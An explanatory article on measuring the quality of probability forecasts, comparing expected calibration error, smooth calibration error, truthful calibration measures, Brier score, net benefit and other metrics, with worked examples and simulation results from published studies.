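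The squared version is easier to correct. If all n cases in a bin have forecast p and true probability q, the expected squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n. An analyst can estimate the second term from the observed frequency and subtract it. The correction works on average, but a single corrected estimate can still be far off, or even negative.

### Reliability curves from isotonic regression

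Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression so that they don't have to choose bins. Resin used the same method to recalibrate forecasts along a curve that never falls. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each one in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher event frequency than the next, the algorithm merges the two.

For example, six cases might have forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The frequency falls from 1 in the second case to 0 in the third, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a frequency of 1/2. This is still higher than the fourth case's 0, so the algorithm adds that case to the group, and the group's frequency becomes 1/3. The frequencies are now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. They never fall, so the algorithm stops. The reliability curve plots these values against the original forecasts.

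Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration as the drop in the Brier score when the fitted values replace the forecasts. Here the score falls from 0.178 to 0.111, so the miscalibration is 0.067. Since the data determine the groups, nobody can pick the bins that make a classifier look best.

However, the curve also follows chance variation in the outcomes, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts usually show some miscalibration. For C, this miscalibration would average 0.0018 over samples of 100 cases, and it would usually be higher for forecasts that all differ. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce. The method also assumes that events are more frequent when forecasts are higher. Where a classifier puts cases in the wrong order, the algorithm merges them, so the curve is flat there instead of falling.

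### Why calibration error cannot replace a proper score

Forecaster A always gives the base rate, so A has an ECE of 0 despite knowing nothing about individual cases. With random outcomes, the frequency would rarely be exactly 0.5, and A's ECE would average about 0.024. Forecaster C gives the true probabilities, but C's ECE would average about 0.033, because C's forecasts form two smaller groups with more chance variation in each. Someone who chose by ECE would therefore tend to prefer A to C.

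Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. All the errors then fall into one group, where positive and negative errors cancel. The result also holds for the other calibration measures in use when they wrote.

Because always forecasting the base rate can minimize calibration error, Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting it together with a proper score.

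### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, ECE can be large for forecasts that are almost calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case: the event never happens in the first and always happens in the second. Forecasting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, but forecasting 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second gives an ECE of 0.49. With equal-width bins, the ECE is still 0.49 if the number of bins is even, but it is 0 if the number is odd and small, because the middle bin then holds both forecasts.

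One proposed measure of calibration is the average absolute difference between the forecasts and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. If the forecasts are 0.49 and 0.51 and the nearest calibrated forecast is 0.5 for everyone, this distance is 0.01. A small distance guarantees that a small change would make the forecasts calibrated, but the result may be uninformative, as it is here, where everyone would get the same forecast.

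If a forecaster has to give every case in a group the same probability, only A's and C's forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the example of 100 cases. D is 0.1 from A and 0.3 from C, so its distance from calibration, the smaller of the two, is 0.10. B is 0.5 from A and 0.1 from C, so its distance is also 0.10, although its ECE is a third of D's.

The distance can depend on information that the forecasts and outcomes do not contain. If individual cases can be told apart, for example by name, a forecaster could give 0.6 to about 31 high-risk and 19 low-risk cases and 0.4 to the rest. These forecasts would be calibrated and only about 0.075 away from D's. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values that fit the same forecasts and outcomes. They prove that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one.

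To estimate the lower distance, they use the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes it as essentially the best available approximation to the true distance. It is the largest possible value of

(1/n) Σ w(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

where the weight w(p) lies between −1 and 1 and cannot change by more than the forecast does. Without the limit on how fast the weight changes, the formula gives the ECE. For D, weights of −1 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.6 give 0.30. With the limit, the two weights can differ by only 0.2, and the result is 0.03. B's forecasts are further apart, so its weights can differ by 1. The smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the lower distance.

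| Measure | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Upper distance from calibration | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.05 | 0.03 |

D has a lower smooth calibration error than B because D's forecasts need only a small change to become A's, but they lead to worse decisions at a threshold of 0.7. Someone who uses D's forecasts takes no action in the high-risk group, which adds an average loss of 0.10 per case, while someone who uses B's makes the right decision in both groups.

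Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 could lose by taking the forecasts at face value instead of using them as well as possible. This loss is at most twice the ECE and at least its square. A low ECE therefore guarantees a low decision loss, but a low distance from calibration does not.

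Błasiok and colleagues suggest that analysts who keep using bins add the bin width to the ECE. Apart from sampling error, this sum is at least as large as the upper distance, so an ECE of 0.02 with bins of width 0.1 means that the forecasts are within 0.12 of perfect calibration.

### Can a forecaster gain by misreporting?

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibration measure as truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities get the lowest expected error by reporting them. Proper scores meet this condition by definition. Haghtalab and colleagues found that existing calibration measures, including the ECE and the smooth calibration error, do not meet it.

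In one example, outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then a certain non-event, then a certain event. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, events will rarely follow exactly half of the 0.5 forecasts, and the average ECE is about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin flip. If the flip produces an event, this forecaster says 0.5 for the certain non-event and 1 for the certain event. If it doesn't, the forecaster says 0 for the certain non-event and 0.5 for the certain event. Each block then has two 0.5 forecasts, exactly one of which is followed by an event, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is still better for the honest forecaster, at 0.083 compared with 0.167 for the dishonest one.

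Forecasters can lower their measured calibration error by misreporting because they know which past errors to offset. Haghtalab and colleagues make such offsetting harder by calculating the smooth calibration error on random subsets of the cases and averaging the results. Misreporting can still lower the expected error, but only by a constant factor, regardless of the number of forecasts.

Hartline and colleagues remove the incentive completely when outcomes are independent and all forecasts are due before any outcome is known. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the forecasts into two bins at a boundary between 0 and 1. In each bin, it sums forecast minus outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by n², and averages the result over all boundaries.

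ECE is the sum of the bins' total errors, ignoring their signs, divided by n. A forecaster can therefore gain by putting more cases in the same bin, where positive and negative errors cancel. The two-bin error adds up the squares of the totals instead, without adjusting for the number of cases in each bin. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, chance then contributes the same amount on average, Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n², however the forecasts divide the cases. Misreporting cannot reduce this amount and can only add error of its own. For the 100 cases with random outcomes, the averages are:

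| Forecaster | ECE | Averaged two-bin error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.024 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.0059 |
| C | 0.033 | 0.0009 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.0099 |

A now ties with C instead of beating it, so the measure still can't replace a proper score. The tie depends on each group having exactly 50 cases. If each case is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, A's average rises to 0.0025 while C's stays at 0.0009. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other forecasts do as well as honest ones when the cases are a random sample.

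*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that complete protection is impossible when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coin flips, and then the probabilities of ten events that are certain to happen. About one time in a thousand, all ten flips land tails. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 0.5 for events that never happened. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 for the certain events ends up with 20 forecasts of 0.5, and half of the events happened. A measure that reliably favours calibrated records over miscalibrated ones will reward this dishonesty.

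With some measures, though, a forecaster can gain very little by being dishonest. Gokul and colleagues start from the smooth calibration error, ignore any amount small enough to be due to chance, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest possible expected error by a percentage that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. However, the measure does not detect slight miscalibration in small samples.

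Forecasting in sequence also makes it harder to protect people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that if a measure limits every such person's loss and gives honest forecasts of fair coins a low error, it must sometimes reward misreporting heavily. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary a little at random, because forecasters then can't exploit exact thresholds. In that case, their measure limits the gain from misreporting to a modest factor, which grows slowly as the random variation gets smaller.

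### Classifiers with many classes

With more than two classes, calibration can mean at least three things:

- Top-class calibration: when the highest probability is 70%, that class is correct 70% of the time. Researchers often call this confidence calibration.
- Classwise calibration: for each class separately, cases given a 70% probability of that class belong to it 70% of the time.
- Full calibration: among cases with the same complete set of probabilities, every class occurs as often as forecast.

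Most reported ECE values for image classifiers cover only the top class, so they do not measure the calibration of the other probabilities. If a classifier always gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to three classes that occur 60%, 0% and 40% of the time, its top-class probability is perfectly calibrated but the other two are each wrong by 0.4.

Top-class calibration can hide errors even with two classes, although Silva Filho and colleagues call the three definitions equivalent in that case. Suppose a classifier forecasts 0.9 for half the cases, of which 80% are events, and 0.1 for the other half, of which none are events. It gives its top class a probability of 0.9 every time and is right 90% of the time, yet both forecasts of the event are too high by 0.1.

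Classwise calibration does not guarantee top-class calibration either. In another example from Silva Filho and colleagues, each row stands for ten cases:

| Forecast for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Actual cases in each class |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 gets a probability of 0.4 in 20 cases and occurs in eight of them, or 40%. Every other probability for a single class also matches how often that class occurs. But in the first and third rows, where the highest probability is 0.4, the top class is correct in only seven of 20 cases. Full calibration would rule out this mismatch, but it is rarely possible to measure. With many classes, hardly any cases have similar probabilities for every class, so most bins would be empty.

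Like Weka's RMSE, the average classwise ECE shrinks as classes are added. For each case, the absolute errors over all the classes add up to at most 2, so with 100 classes the average cannot exceed 0.02. A value of 0.01 would be good for two classes but half the maximum for 100.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the truthful approach to classwise and full calibration by using squared errors without dividing by bin size. Top-class calibration needs an extra correction, because a forecaster can change which class is on top. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, reporting 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 puts the second class on top with the right probability. The variance of its outcome is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the first class, so the expected error is lower. Lu and colleagues add a small penalty for wrong top classes, which gives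 the honest report the lowest expected error again.

One study tested the measures on versions of an image classifier trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes. The relation between calibration and the quality of the predictions reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000 if calibration was measured by the usual top-class calibration error, but stayed the same under the truthful measures.

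## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

In a simulation, researchers know the true probabilities, so they can measure how far each forecast is from them. For the four forecasters in the 100 cases, the average squared distance is 0.16 for A, 0.01 for B, 0 for C and 0.09 for D. The expected Brier score is this average plus 0.09 for the uncertainty of the outcomes. With real data, researchers can only estimate the total, and the estimate varies by chance.

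### Good scores for bad forecasts

Hoessly simulated samples of 300 or 1,000 cases and ran each setting 5,000 times. In some settings the true probabilities came from standard distributions, such as an even spread from 0 to 1. In others they came from two logistic regressions fitted to a US health survey from 2007–2008, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. The forecasts were the true probabilities, either unchanged or with an error added. Hoessly set any forecast below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

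| True probabilities | Forecasts | Median Brier score | Middle 95% of runs, 300 cases | Middle 95% of runs, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 0 to 1 | Perfect | 0.167 | 0.144–0.190 | 0.154–0.179 |
| Even spread, 0 to 1 | Random errors of up to 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.156–0.203 | 0.165–0.193 |
| Smoking | Perfect | 0.168 | 0.145–0.191 | 0.156–0.181 |
| Smoking | 0.1 too high | 0.178 | 0.161–0.196 | 0.169–0.188 |
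| Osteoporosis | Perfect | 0.054 | 0.037–0.074 | 0.045–0.065 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.1 too high | 0.064 | 0.050–0.080 | 0.057–0.073 |

The biased osteoporosis forecasts averaged about 17% for a condition that 7% of people had. Their median score was 0.064, still far better than the 0.168 of the perfect smoking forecasts, because most people clearly do not have osteoporosis and smoking is harder to predict.

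Skill scores correct the order here, at about 0.02 for the biased osteoporosis forecasts and 0.13 for the perfect smoking forecasts. But they still rank some other pairs wrongly. When the risks are evenly spread, forecasts with errors of up to 0.2 have a skill score of 0.28, about twice that of the perfect smoking forecasts.

Equal base rates do not solve the problem either. Hoessly's two populations, discussed earlier, both had a base rate of 50%, but perfect forecasts in one scored 0.200, worse than the flawed forecasts in the other. The text of the 2025 preprint gives the distribution of risks behind the 0.200 as Beta(5,5), but the table gives it as Beta(2,2), whose risks are less concentrated around 0.5. The table is correct, because the expected score of perfect forecasts under Beta(a,b) is ab/((a + b)(a + b + 1)), which is 0.200 for Beta(2,2) and 0.227 for Beta(5,5). The error does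 not affect the conclusion, since perfect forecasts score worse than the flawed ones under either distribution.

The journal version, published in January 2026, replaces this comparison with a new one. Hoessly draws risks from Beta(1,3), which gives a base rate of 25%, and adds random errors of up to 0.1 to the forecasts. These forecasts usually score better than the perfect smoking forecasts, with an expected score of about 0.153 compared with 0.168, although the two base rates are almost the same.

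### Two kinds of error with the same score

Hoessly also compared forecasts that were always 0.1 too high with forecasts that were 0.1 too high or too low at random. With evenly spread risks and 1,000 cases, both had a median Brier score of 0.176. Calibration-in-the-large was 0.095 for the first and 0 for the second. (It was not quite 0.1 because forecasts could not go above 1.)

The constant bias and the random errors have the same squared size, but only the bias is easy to repair. Subtracting 0.1 from every biased forecast would bring the score back almost to 0.167. With the random errors, half the cases that get a forecast of 0.5 have a true probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, so the event happens in 50% of them. The event rate matches the forecast in the same way for every forecast between 0.1 and 0.9, which covers 80% of the cases. A reliability diagram would show good calibration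 over that range, and recalibration would not help there. In the three-part split of the Brier score, the constant bias is mostly a calibration term and the random error is mostly grouping loss.

For osteoporosis, the random errors made the average forecast 0.03 too high. Most of the true risks are below 0.1, so downward errors could lower a forecast only to 0, while upward errors kept their full size. The median Brier score was 0.061 instead of 0.064.

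### Chance, and two models tested on the same cases

With 300 cases and evenly spread risks, a perfect forecaster usually scored between 0.144 and 0.190, and a flawed one, with errors of up to 0.2, usually scored between 0.156 and 0.203. The widths of these ranges imply that the flawed forecaster would score better about 24% of the time if the two were tested on different sets of 300 patients. If both were tested on the same 300 patients, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

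The difference arises because forecasters with the same patients also share their luck. If many unlikely outcomes happen, both scores get worse together, and the gap between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by working with the difference in squared error for each case:

- Difference for case i: dᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)² − (p′ᵢ − yᵢ)²
- Difference in Brier score: the average of the dᵢ
- Standard error of that difference: the standard deviation of the dᵢ, divided by √n

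Suppose the outcomes of the 100 cases vary at random. B's squared error on a case is 0.01 lower than C's when the more likely outcome happens and 0.19 higher when it does not. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, so the standard error of their mean is 0.006. The separate standard errors are 0.030 for B's score and 0.024 for C's. Combining them as if the scores were independent would give 0.038, which is more than six times too large. B has a 2% chance of beating C on the same 100 cases, but would have about a 39% chance if each forecast a separate set of 100.

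Overlapping intervals for two Brier scores are weak evidence that two models perform equally well on the same test set. Hoessly recommends bootstrap intervals, which are computed from many new samples drawn with replacement from the test cases. An analyst can compare two models by scoring both on each new sample and recording the difference.

Samples of this size are common. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which the median sample had 1,250 cases and a quarter of the samples had 353 or fewer. With 300 cases, even perfect forecasts sometimes scored worse than a constant forecast equal to the outcome's frequency in the sample. This happened in 1.9% of runs for osteoporosis and in 6.0% when the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. A slightly negative skill score in a small sample therefore doesn't prove that a model is useless, especially as the constant forecast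 is calculated from the same outcomes it is scored on.

### Which measures follow the distance from the truth

Hoessly added errors by hand, whereas Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, trained neural networks and used the errors that resulted. They started with about 23,700 photographs of faces, each with the person's age, and gave every person an invented risk of disease that depended only on age. They then drew at random whether each person got the disease. They trained the networks on 16,641 photographs and outcomes, without the ages or the risks, and used another 4,738 photographs for tuning and 2,329 for testing.

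They repeated this with five rules for turning age into risk, and compared standard training with several methods meant to improve the predicted probabilities. For each method they reported the squared distance from the true probabilities, along with the measures that can be calculated without knowing those probabilities. Their graphs show that the Brier score followed the distance most consistently, but they report no correlation coefficients. The rank correlations below are calculated from their published scores for 11 methods. A value of 1 means that a measure ranks the methods in the same order as the distance does.

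| Risk | Brier score | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | Kolmogorov–Smirnov error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age/100 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 + age/300 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Age/250 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Five steps from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov error needs no bins. The cases are sorted by forecast, and the error is the largest gap between the running totals of the forecasts and the outcomes, divided by the number of cases. With only 11 methods, small differences between these correlations mean little.

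The Brier score does well because, on the same test cases, its expected value is the squared distance plus a constant. When the risk was age/100, the Brier score exceeded the squared distance by 0.176 to 0.180 for every method. The correlation was weaker where the methods were nearly equal. With a risk of 0.35 + age/300, their squared distances ranged only from 0.0038 to 0.0048, and random variation in the test outcomes was enough to change their order.

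Expected calibration error (ECE) was more misleading about how close the forecasts were to the true probabilities. When the risk was age/100, a network with standard training had an ECE of 0.123, and one trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already predicts well, had an ECE of 0.053. Their squared distances from the true probabilities were almost equal, at 0.0421 and 0.0413. When the risk was age/250, an average of five networks had the lowest ECE of all 11 methods but ranked ninth on squared distance.

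The RMSE ranked the methods nearly correctly but made the differences between them look small, because most of it came from the uncertainty of the outcomes. With a risk of age/100, a forecast error of 0.01 is equivalent to misjudging someone's age by a year. Compared with the true risks, the standard network's forecasts were off by a root mean square of 21 years, and those of the best method, which Liu and colleagues designed, by 13 years. That is more than a third lower, but the RMSE, calculated from the outcomes, fell by only 5%, from 0.467 to 0.444.

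Liu and colleagues also found that error on the training data can fall while the forecast probabilities get worse. The networks' forecasts first moved towards the true probabilities. With further training, the networks memorized who had got the disease, and their forecasts collapsed to 0 or 1. The same happened with a logistic regression trained on 500 cases with 500 features each. It did not happen when the researchers drew new outcomes from the true probabilities in every round of training, which is impossible with real patients.

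### Net benefit and the Brier score

Even the true distance does not settle which forecasts lead to better decisions at one threshold. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared the Brier score with net benefit, which counts the patients who are rightly treated and subtracts a penalty for those treated unnecessarily:

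Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the threshold, the lowest risk at which a patient should have treatment. At a threshold of 5%, missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, so the penalty for each unnecessary treatment is 1/19. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the base rate minus L/(1 − t), where L is the average loss from decisions. At any one threshold, net benefit therefore ranks forecasters in the same order as the losses calculated earlier for A to D. At the 5% threshold, it is 0.474 for D and 0.447 for B.

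Assel and colleagues considered a setting where 20% of cancer patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless and missing cancer that has spread is dangerous, so a low risk threshold for removing them makes sense. The study included a specific test, which finds 50% of the patients whose cancer has spread and correctly clears 95% of the others, and a sensitive test, which finds 95% and clears 50%. It also included a model that estimates each patient's risk, and versions of that model with the risks shifted up or down. Assel and colleagues calculated the results from formulas and checked them by simulation.

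| Test, model or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model with risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model with risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
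| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has a better Brier score than the sensitive test, although the sensitive test has a much higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%. The Brier score is also better for the model that understates risk than for the one that overstates it, and better for treating no one than for treating everyone. The sensitive test and the calibrated model have the same Brier score, but the test has the higher net benefit at all three thresholds.

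The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. With a base rate of 70% and a threshold of 80%, where unnecessary treatment is the greater harm, the more sensitive test has a better Brier score than the more specific one (0.109 against 0.121) but a lower net benefit (0.39 against 0.44).

Part of the disagreement comes from how Assel and colleagues turned tests and policies into forecasts. They scored "treat everyone" as a forecast of 100% for every patient, which gives a Brier score of 0.80. But a surgeon with a threshold of 5% would also treat everyone if each forecast were 20%, which gives a score of 0.16.

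The specific test has a similar problem. Its Brier score of 0.117 uses the frequency of disease after each result, and 11.6% of patients with a negative result have the disease. Someone with a threshold of 5% should treat these patients too, but the test's net benefit of 0.098 comes from leaving them untreated. Treating them raises the net benefit to 0.158. The sensitive test is still better, at 0.169, but its advantage falls from 0.071 to 0.011.

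### One threshold or many

A real conflict remains, because the sensitive test is better at thresholds just below 20% and the specific test is better just above it, while the Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It was never meant to measure value at a single threshold. Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score is an overall measure of predictions, independent of any clinical situation, and say they use it themselves in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide which test or model doctors should adopt.

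Flores and colleagues' answer, a Brier score limited to thresholds from a to b, is simple to calculate. They raise forecasts below a to a and lower forecasts above b to b, and do the same to the outcomes. If p* and y* are the results, the average loss over this range is:

[average of (y − p*)² − average of (y − y*)²] / (2(b − a))

For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the limited score is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.080 for the specific one, so it agrees with net benefit. When Flores and colleagues repeated Assel's comparison, their version closely followed the ranking by net benefit at 5%.

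They also applied it to real breast cancer data, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment run from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the other three models' 0.0263, but its loss within the recommended range was about 18% lower than theirs.

Net benefit at a single threshold ignores any error that does not move a forecast across that threshold. Zhu and colleagues simulated a million cases and exaggerated the forecasts of a perfectly calibrated model, pushing those of 0.3 or more upward and the rest downward. The Brier score rose from 0.157 to 0.178, but net benefit at a threshold of 0.3 stayed at 0.384. A patient whose own threshold was 0.5 could get the wrong advice from the exaggerated forecasts. Another calibrated model in the simulation also had a Brier score of 0.157, but its net benefit was only 0.327.

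*The continuous net benefit* (2024) derives both the Brier score and the likelihood from net benefit by weighting the thresholds differently. The dispute is therefore about how much weight each decision should get.

In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) make a similar case against the F score, which combines the share of events found with the share of alarms that are right. In their cancer example, the usual version of the score favours a more specific test, while net benefit favours the most sensitive one.

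### Risks and errors chosen by the researchers

Simulations prove that a measure can mislead, but not how often it misleads in practice. Assel and colleagues looked for situations in which they expected the Brier score to produce a strange ranking. In Hoessly's simulations, the forecast errors were either constant or independent of the true risk, whereas a real classifier may be accurate for common kinds of patient and badly wrong for rare ones.

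The "true" risks are also simpler than real ones. Hoessly's osteoporosis risks come from a regression with ten predictors, such as age, weight and vitamin D. If bone scans or family history would separate people further, their real risks are more spread out, and the best possible Brier score is below 0.054. Liu and colleagues made risk depend on age alone, which is partly visible in a face. The close link they found between the Brier score and the forecasts' distance from the true risks should hold for any risks, given enough test cases, but their comparison of training methods may not carry over to diseases whose causes a photograph does not show.

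## Comparisons of measures across many classifiers

To find out how often measures rank real classifiers in the same order, researchers train many models on many datasets, score each model with many measures, and compare the rankings. They usually report rank correlations, which run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

For the four forecasters in the 100 cases, RMSE and MAE have a rank correlation of 0.8. D ranks third and A last on both measures, but C ranks first on RMSE and B ranks first on MAE. Two measures can therefore give similar rankings overall and still differ on which model is best.

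The correlation also depends on which models are compared. RMSE and the gap between forecast and frequency have a rank correlation of only 0.1 across the four forecasters. Without A, the correlation would be 1, because C ranks first, B second and D third on both measures.

### The early studies

The best-known comparisons date from 2004 to 2009. Their results for particular learning methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the measures they tested are still in use.

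Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compared nine measures in *Data Mining in Metric Space* (2004). Caruana lists them in *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?*, a summary of a talk. Squared error, log loss and calibration assess probabilities. The other six are accuracy, the F score, lift, the area under the ROC curve, average precision and the point where precision equals recall. These depend only on the labels or the order of the forecasts.

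The 2004 study mapped the measures, placing similar ones close together, and calculated correlations between them. *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009) reports that squared error and log loss were strongly correlated, and notes that the 2004 study covered only two-class problems and fairly large datasets.

Ferri and colleagues compared 18 measures on 30 datasets of 80 to 5,000 cases, half of them with more than two classes. They used Weka to train six kinds of model: a decision tree, a boosted set of ten trees, naive Bayes, logistic regression, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. They repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave 600 results per dataset and 18,000 in all. They calculated the correlations between measures within each dataset and averaged them, because the number of classes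 and the difficulty of the cases affect the scores.

These are the average rank correlations, with every measure turned so that higher is better:

| | Kappa | Absolute error | Squared error | Log loss | Calibration loss | Calibration by bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Absolute error | | | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
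| Squared error | | | | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Log loss | | | | | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Calibration loss | | | | | | 0.29 |

Kappa and accuracy almost always agreed, because each comparison used a single dataset, which kept the class frequencies nearly fixed. Measures based on predicted labels differed more on datasets with unequal classes. Squared error agreed more with accuracy (0.88) than with absolute error (0.73), although both errors use the probabilities. One likely reason is that absolute error rewards overstated confidence, which favours models that give forecasts near 0 and 1.

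Log loss had much weaker correlations than in the 2004 study. Ferri and colleagues suggest that how zero probabilities were handled may explain this. They replaced any probability below 0.00001 with that value and used base-2 logarithms, so the loss was 16.6 when the correct class was given zero probability, compared with 1 when it was given 0.5. A few losses of 16.6 can determine how classifiers rank on a small test set.

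### Why two calibration measures disagreed

The two calibration measures had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with each other, lower than either had with squared error. They group the cases differently. Calibration loss groups cases with the same forecast and averages the squared gaps between each group's forecast and its share of events. Calibration by bins sorts the cases by forecast, slides a window holding a tenth of them along the list, and compares the forecasts in each window with the share of events there.

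Both calibration measures behave more like measures of error on small test sets. If no two cases have the same forecast, each group in the calibration loss has one case and a frequency of 0 or 1, so the loss equals the squared error. Calibration by bins equals the absolute error if each window holds one case. Fourteen of the 30 datasets had fewer than 500 cases, so each test fold had fewer than 100 cases and each window fewer than ten. Some of the correlation between squared error and calibration loss may therefore come from the way calibration was estimated.

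The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, so it should correlate somewhat with calibration. But with a correlation of 0.66 or 0.67, a model with a lower squared error can easily be less well calibrated.

### Adding noise to the forecasts

Ferri and colleagues also tested whether each measure gave a better score to the better of two artificial models. They drew 100 forecasts at random between 0 and 1 and labeled every case with a forecast above 0.5 as an event. To create the better model, they replaced ten of the forecasts with new random numbers. To create the worse model, they replaced those ten and ten more.

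The better model gets about 95% of the labels right and the worse one about 90%. Yet the worse model starts out better calibrated, as Ferri and colleagues note. The set-up implies these average results:

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| RMSE | 0.329 | 0.365 |
| Brier score | 0.1083 | 0.1333 |
| Calibration term | 0.0608 | 0.0433 |
| Refinement | 0.0475 | 0.0900 |

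Before replacement, an event always follows a forecast of 0.6, so the forecasts are far too cautious. Random replacements make some of the high forecasts wrong, which lowers their event frequency from 100% to 95% in the better model and 90% in the worse one, closer to most of the forecasts. Calibration improves because the model has lost information. The better model still has the better Brier score because its advantage in refinement is larger than its disadvantage in calibration.

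Ferri and colleagues then added noise to both models' forecasts, starting with none and rising to random shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction. In a separate test, they left the forecasts alone and replaced a growing share of the recorded outcomes with random ones. They ran 10,000 trials at each noise level and counted how often each measure chose the worse model. The averages over all levels were about:

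| Measure | Noise in the forecasts | Noise in the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9% | 31% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 9% | 31% |
| Absolute error | 13% | 31% |
| Kappa | 18% | 29% |

Kappa did worst in the first test because noise can push forecasts across the 0.5 threshold and change their labels. Squared error probably did better than absolute error because it gives more weight to large errors. A randomly replaced forecast can be off by nearly 1, whereas most of the noise shifts forecasts by less.

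Kappa had a small advantage when the outcomes were noisy. In kappa, a wrongly recorded outcome counts as one wrong label however confident the forecast was, but it can add a very large squared error to a good, confident forecast. Log loss did worst in this test, at 33%. It also did worst when the forecasts were very noisy, because many of them then reached 0 or 1.

These percentages apply to one artificial comparison, in which the better model was always the one that had kept more information. They show how well a measure detects lost information, but not how well it detects miscalibration when two models sort the cases equally well.

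### Choosing a model from a small sample

Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007), in *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, studied how much someone loses by choosing a model by one measure when others judge it by another. They trained about 2,000 models of ten types on each of 11 two-class problems. They used 4,000 cases to train each model and another 1,000 to recalibrate it with a logistic curve.

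They then chose the best model by each measure on a selection set of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 cases. On a separate test set, they measured how far this model fell short, by the final measure, of the best model available. They repeated this five times with different splits of the data.

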